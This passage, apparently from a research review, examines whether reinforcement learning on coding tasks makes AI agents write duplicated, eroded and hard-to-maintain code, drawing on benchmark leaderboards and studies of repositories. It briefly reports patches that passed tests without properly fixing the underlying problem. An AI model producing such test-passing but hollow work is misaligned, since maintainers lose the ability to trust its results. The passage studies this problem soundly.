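The right measure depends on the claim. To show that code is harder to maintain, researchers need to have somebody try to maintain it, and the result should take precedence if it conflicts with measures of the code's structure. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) similarly notes that static analysis can examine properties relevant to maintenance but can't by itself establish the long-term effects of using agents. To show that code is less abstract, researchers have to examine its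 structure, and duplication is more informative than a complexity score that an agent can lower by splitting functions. The seven pairs of branches in forge are a failure of abstraction whether or not they make the next feature harder to add.

The behavioural measures are also incomplete. Agents made the later changes in all these experiments, and people may find the same code harder to work with. Success rates leave out effort, which is half of what maintainability means, and a fixed set of tests covers only the changes its designers thought of. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) replaces tests with tournaments in which agents repeatedly revise a program that then competes against others. This allows open-ended development, but a program can win through better tactics as well as better structure.

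None of these experiments varied the models' training, so none can show whether per-task outcome rewards caused the duplication or the inherited mistakes. Chen and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence. When they gave later rounds more weight in the score, models from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose in the rankings, while those from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell. They conjecture that the companies' training strategies explain this. But a model that works more slowly would also rise, and the companies' models differ in many ways besides training.

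CodeThread's two-step design could directly test the effect of training if one model wrote the first-stage code before and after reinforcement learning, and a single separate agent built on both versions. Reliably detecting a five-point difference would take roughly 550 tasks if the two versions led to different results about 18 per cent of the time, as human and agent code did in CodeThread. The first-stage agents should also design the interfaces themselves, or the experiment would again leave out most decisions about abstraction.

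## Trends across model releases and in working repositories

If per-task outcome rewards make code harder to maintain, and developers keep increasing this kind of training, newer models should write worse code than older ones. Scores have not generally declined across successive models. Some measures have improved considerably, while others have improved for some companies' models and worsened for others'.

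### Successive models on SlopCodeBench

The most detailed series comes from the benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, runs a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench*. The leaderboard adds newer models to those Orlanski and colleagues tested. In the table, erosion is the share of a program's complexity in its most heavily branched functions, and verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or wasteful. The last column counts only duplicated lines. Effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

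| Model | Effort | Erosion | Verbosity | Duplicated lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | High | 0.73 | 0.50 | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High | 0.64 | 0.46 | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 0.51 | 0.33 | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 0.70 | 0.23 | 1.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 0.56 | 0.16 | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 0.70 | 0.43 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | High | 0.75 | 0.44 | 11.2% |
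| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 0.76 | 0.48 | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.70 | 0.35 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.2% |

From GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.5, erosion and verbosity both fell by about a third, and duplication fell by more than half. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, erosion and verbosity rose a little. Erosion scores vary between checkpoints with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so if each of the 36 problems counts as one observation, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.045. Chance could explain the rise in erosion between the Opus models, which is about 1.4 standard errors, but is unlikely to explain the fall between the GPT models, which is about five.

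The first two OpenAI models are Codex models, which the company specialised for coding. They may have had more reinforcement learning on programming tasks than the general models that followed, which would fit the hypothesis. But model size also matters. GPT-5.4 mini had an erosion of 0.66, compared with 0.51 for the full GPT-5.4.

The newest models are harder to compare with earlier models because most of those ran at high effort and the newest did not. Raising effort from medium to extra high lowered Opus 5.5's erosion score from 0.70 to 0.50 without further training. That drop is almost as large as OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.5. If erosion falls steadily with effort, Opus 5.5 would score between 0.50 and 0.70 at high effort, below Opus 4.7. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra would score between 0.56 and 0.70, above GPT-5.5.

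GPT-6 Astra also duplicates much less code than GPT-5.5, and the two changes may be connected. Suppose a program has four nearly identical functions, each with a complexity of 6. None exceeds the threshold of 10, so erosion is zero. If an agent merges them into one function with several options and a complexity of 12, erosion rises to 1, even though the merge removed the duplication. Erosion can therefore rise when code becomes more abstract, which is another reason to give more weight to the duplication measure.

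The duplication figures also need caution, because a single run can give an odd result. GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, duplicated 2.5 per cent of its lines at medium effort and 20.3 per cent at extra high. Snorkel AI also lists more than 75 per cent of lines as matching wasteful patterns in every run, which can't be right if verbosity includes those lines, because verbosity never exceeds 51 per cent.

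The leaderboard doesn't list which prompt was used, though the prompt can change the score considerably. GPT-5.4 at high effort appears three times, with erosion of 0.28, 0.39 and 0.51, and these scores match the three prompts in Orlanski and colleagues' experiment. The table above uses the plain prompt, but a newer model's score could reflect a different one. The problems are also public, so developers could have studied them and trained their models to do well on them.

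### A model and its parent

One pair on the leaderboard, Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2, comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Cursor trained Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 with further pretraining and then reinforcement learning on code.

| Measure | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints passing all core tests | 39.8% | 52.6% |
| Erosion | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Duplicated lines | 9.8% | 10.8% |

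Composer 2 solved many more checkpoints than Kimi K2.5, but its code was about as eroded and repetitive. The two models ran in different harnesses, but this probably had little effect on erosion, because Kimi K2.5's erosion score was between 0.71 and 0.72 in all three harnesses tested. With this many problems, a difference in erosion of less than about 0.08 could have gone undetected.

The pair is evidence that a developer can do a lot of reinforcement learning on code without making its structure noticeably worse. But Cursor also rewarded succinctness and coding style, so the pair doesn't test a reward based only on per-task outcomes. The style rewards may have offset some damage, but if so, they didn't improve the code beyond Kimi's level. Kimi K2.5's developer, Moonshot AI, had also used reinforcement learning on it before release, so it isn't a baseline without reinforcement learning.

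### Maintainers' verdicts over time

In METR's blind review, the reasons for rejecting patches changed from one Claude model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the share of accepted patches hardly rose, but many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. Complaints about quality can therefore become more common as more patches work well enough for quality to be the main objection.

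GPT-5 trailed the Claude models on code quality in METR's review. But in Patel and colleagues' CodeThread experiment, it lost less performance than the other three models when it built on its own code, at least on the three larger benchmarks. Maintainers and later agents may need different things from code, so the ranking of models depends on the measure.

METR also estimated that the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance widened by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. The estimate depends heavily on which data it includes. It drops to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if only models that were the best available when they came out are included, which leaves out GPT-5. The gap widened by 21.4 points a year for Sphinx but narrowed by 12.1 for scikit-learn.

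Even if the gap were clearly widening, that wouldn't show that patches were getting worse, because the gap also grows when more patches pass and maintainers reject the same share of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. Suppose maintainers had rejected 42 per cent of the passing patches from each, which is the adjusted average for all five models. The gap would then have grown from 13 to 28 points in about fifteen months, or roughly 12 points a year. METR's estimate is slightly lower, so its data are consistent with no change in the quality of passing patches.

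### Comparisons between current models

Kadam's October 2026 review reports that maintainability rises with capability across thirteen current models. More capable models have presumably had more training of every kind, including reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning seriously harms maintainability, something else about these models must more than offset the harm. But the review compares different models at one time, so it can't show how reinforcement learning changed any of them.

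Sonar, which sells the code-analysis tool SonarQube, reports a less favourable pattern. According to Kadam, Sonar's analysis of Java assignments found that a newer model passed more tests but made more severe bugs. In a related preprint, Sonar's staff found "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing programs. Sonar has a commercial interest in showing that working code still needs analysis. Its finding could also conflict less with Kadam's than it seems to. A better model solves harder problems, and its passing programs may have more issues simply because they are longer.

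Scores on FrontierCode, the benchmark based on maintainers' criteria, suggest improvement. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3 per cent on the 100 hardest tasks and 51.8 per cent on all 150, according to Lu and colleagues. Opus 5.5 later scored 54.6 per cent on version 1.1, but it is unclear whether that score covers the 100 hardest tasks, which is the set Epoch AI reports, or all 150. The gain is about 20 points in the first case and less than three in the second. The open model Kimi rose from 16 per cent on the 100 hardest tasks with K2.6 to 44.2 per cent on version 1.1 with K3, though it is also unclear which tasks the later score covers. Version 1.1 also gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online.

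Much of the rise could come from fewer bugs rather than better design. The more demanding version 2.0 also reveals differences between models that had looked similar. Cognition reports that Opus 5.5 scored about 9 points lower on it than on version 1.1, while Kimi K3 scored more than 26 points lower, at 17.7 per cent. Prompts in the new version leave more for the agent to infer, such as when to reuse an existing abstraction. Progress on smaller or fully specified tasks may therefore be a poor guide to performance on the work where design matters most.

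### A programmer's contrary impression

Ronacher (2026), who created the web framework Flask, reports in *The Coming Loop* that some code is getting worse. He describes the code that current models write with little supervision as "too defensive, too complex, too local in its reasoning". He says the models duplicate code, invent bad abstractions and add fallbacks for bad states that they should make impossible.

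The price calculator could make the bad state impossible by accepting only countries from a fixed list, so that an unsupported country could never reach the calculation. Ronacher finds that models seldom produce such designs, even with a lot of steering. When they do, they still write handlers for errors that can no longer occur.

He thinks that code from the most hands-off tools in June 2026 was worse than what he and others had been producing the previous autumn, and he attributes this to less human involvement. An agent might now work for thirty minutes or more without interruption, whereas a programmer would previously have stepped in. Some programmers go further and run agents in loops, in which software decides whether a task is finished and restarts the agent if it isn't. If each pass adds a little more defensive code, the program becomes harder to understand while appearing more robust.

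SlopCodeBench supports part of this account, since erosion usually grows when agents keep extending a program and nobody reviews the code. But more work within each step doesn't seem to be the problem. Opus 5.5 wrote much less eroded code at extra-high effort than at medium, and Claude Fable 5.1, a later version of the model that Ronacher gives as an example, had an erosion of only 0.47 at extra-high effort. Ronacher is also comparing different projects and ways of working from memory and judging them by his own taste. His impression is useful evidence about the code programmers now get from their tools, but he doesn't claim that changes in training made it worse.

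### Why model releases can't isolate the reward

Developers generally don't publish the mix of rewards they use to train their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether a new model had more test-only training than the previous one, or any at all. A company may train on ten times as many tasks while using quality graders on most of them. Cursor, Cognition and Cosine all say they reward some aspect of quality, and larger companies may do the same without saying so.

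A trend in either direction therefore has several possible explanations, even apart from changes in pretraining data and model size. If the code written by a company's models gets cleaner, test rewards may be harmless, or quality graders may be masking the harm. If the code gets messier, the company may have increased test-only training or just lowered the default effort. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models moved in opposite directions on SlopCodeBench for several releases, which would be surprising if a training method they share had a strong effect that nothing else could offset.

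The trends still contradict the simplest prediction, that more reinforcement learning inevitably makes code worse. GPT-5.5 wrote less duplicated code than GPT-5.2-Codex, and GPT-6 Astra wrote even less. Either the training does not have that effect, or the models' developers already know how to counter it.

A company could provide much better evidence by running SlopCodeBench on checkpoints saved throughout one training run and reporting what share of the reward came from tests. If duplication rose steadily while tests were the only source of reward, the rise would be hard to attribute to anything outside the training.

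### Projects that adopted Cursor

Studies of working repositories include reviewers, deadlines and the way people use agents, all of which benchmarks leave out. This makes the studies more realistic but also makes it harder to separate causes.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), by He, Miller and colleagues, has one of the better designs. It is a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change in open-source GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with the change over the same period in similar projects that did not. For example, if warnings from a code analyser rose from 200 to 280 in the projects that adopted Cursor and from 200 to 230 in the others, the estimated effect of adoption would be 50 extra warnings.

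Kadam quotes the study as finding that adoption brought a "large, but transient" increase in development speed. There were also substantial, lasting increases in analyser warnings and code complexity. Because the method accounts for changes that affect both groups, this is much stronger evidence than a graph of warnings rising since AI assistants became popular.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed alike without Cursor, which is false if teams tend to adopt a new tool just as they begin adding many features. A short burst of work can also permanently raise the number of warnings, even if the new code is no worse than the old. For example, if a project has 10,000 lines and 200 warnings, adding 3,000 lines with the same density of warnings adds 60 more. Warnings and complexity at a given project size are therefore more informative than totals.

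Even if code quality did fall, the study would not show that reinforcement learning caused the decline. Cursor is an editor that gives programmers access to models from several companies. Adopting it changes the model, how much code people write, and how closely they read it, all at about the same time.

### Commits, duplication and vendors' data

According to Kadam, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) attributes issues found by static analysis to individual AI-authored commits in thousands of GitHub repositories. Most of the issues were code smells, and a substantial share remained in the latest version of the code.

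Tracing an issue to the commit that introduced it is a better way to tell who wrote the faulty line than comparing whole projects. But the persistence of these issues is hard to interpret without the same figure for human commits, because people also leave minor warnings unfixed for years. The method also depends on recognising AI-authored commits. Model-written code that a programmer commits under her own name has no obvious marker, and it may be better or worse than code an agent commits itself.

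Patel and colleagues cite several large analyses that found that code duplication and churn (code that people rewrite or delete soon after adding it) rose as AI assistants spread. This correlation doesn't show whether the duplication comes from models that copy code or from programmers who accept more copies than before.

GitClear, which sells software for analysing development work, reports similar trends. It found that, among changed lines, the share of copied and pasted code rose, while the share of moved code, which it treats as a sign of refactoring, fell. Kadam classes GitClear's and Sonar's reports as grey literature, meaning work published outside the usual academic channels, and does not count them as evidence for or against any technique.

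GitClear's second trend, the falling share of moved lines, could arise even if people refactored as much as ever. Suppose a team changes 100,000 lines a year, of which 20,000 are moved lines. If AI assistance doubles the total by adding new code and the team still moves 20,000 lines, the share of moved lines falls from 20 to 10 per cent. The project may still suffer, because a larger codebase probably needs more refactoring. But the lower share wouldn't be evidence that the model writes less abstract code than before.

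Orlanski and colleagues compared 321 human repositories before and after January 2024, when AI assistance was becoming common. Median verbosity rose by 0.002 and median erosion by 0.014, and 59 per cent of the projects became more eroded. They describe this as consistent with a small increase in poor code since then.

Ordinary ageing could explain the whole increase in erosion. In the same sample of human projects, erosion typically rose by about 0.005 from one sampled commit to the next. Each of the 321 projects had at least three commits on each side of the date, so the midpoints of the two periods were at least three commits apart. At the usual rate, erosion would have risen by about 0.016 over three commits, slightly more than the actual increase.

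### More code and less review

Faster output can lower the quality of a codebase even if the model writes code the same way as before. Suppose a team reviews 20 patches a week, and one in five repeats a function that the project already has. The reviewers catch 60 per cent of the four repeats, so on average 1.6 get through. AI assistance then doubles the number of patches and halves the time reviewers have for each one, while the share that repeat a function stays at one in five. If the reviewers now catch only 40 per cent of the eight repeats, 4.8 get through, three times as many as before.

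Ronacher describes a related change in habits, with people increasingly merging code they can't fully explain. A programmer who has written a calculation three times by hand is likely to notice the repetition and move it into a function. If an agent writes the copies instead, she may never see the repetition. She may also keep code she would once have treated as a throwaway prototype, because tidying it takes longer than generating it.

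A larger volume of code and weaker review would raise duplication and warnings in repositories whether or not reinforcement learning had affected the model. This would happen even if the model wrote cleaner code than the people it was helping, as long as these effects outweighed the improvement. Conversely, strict reviewers could keep a project clean while the patches they receive get worse.

Researchers could separate some of these causes by comparing patches from the weeks before and after a coding tool changed its default model. The developers, projects and review practices would mostly stay the same, so a sudden change in how often patches duplicate existing functions would probably come from the model. The researchers would need records of which model wrote each patch, including patches that reviewers rejected or corrected before merging. To connect the change to the reward, they would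 also need to know how the two models' training differed.
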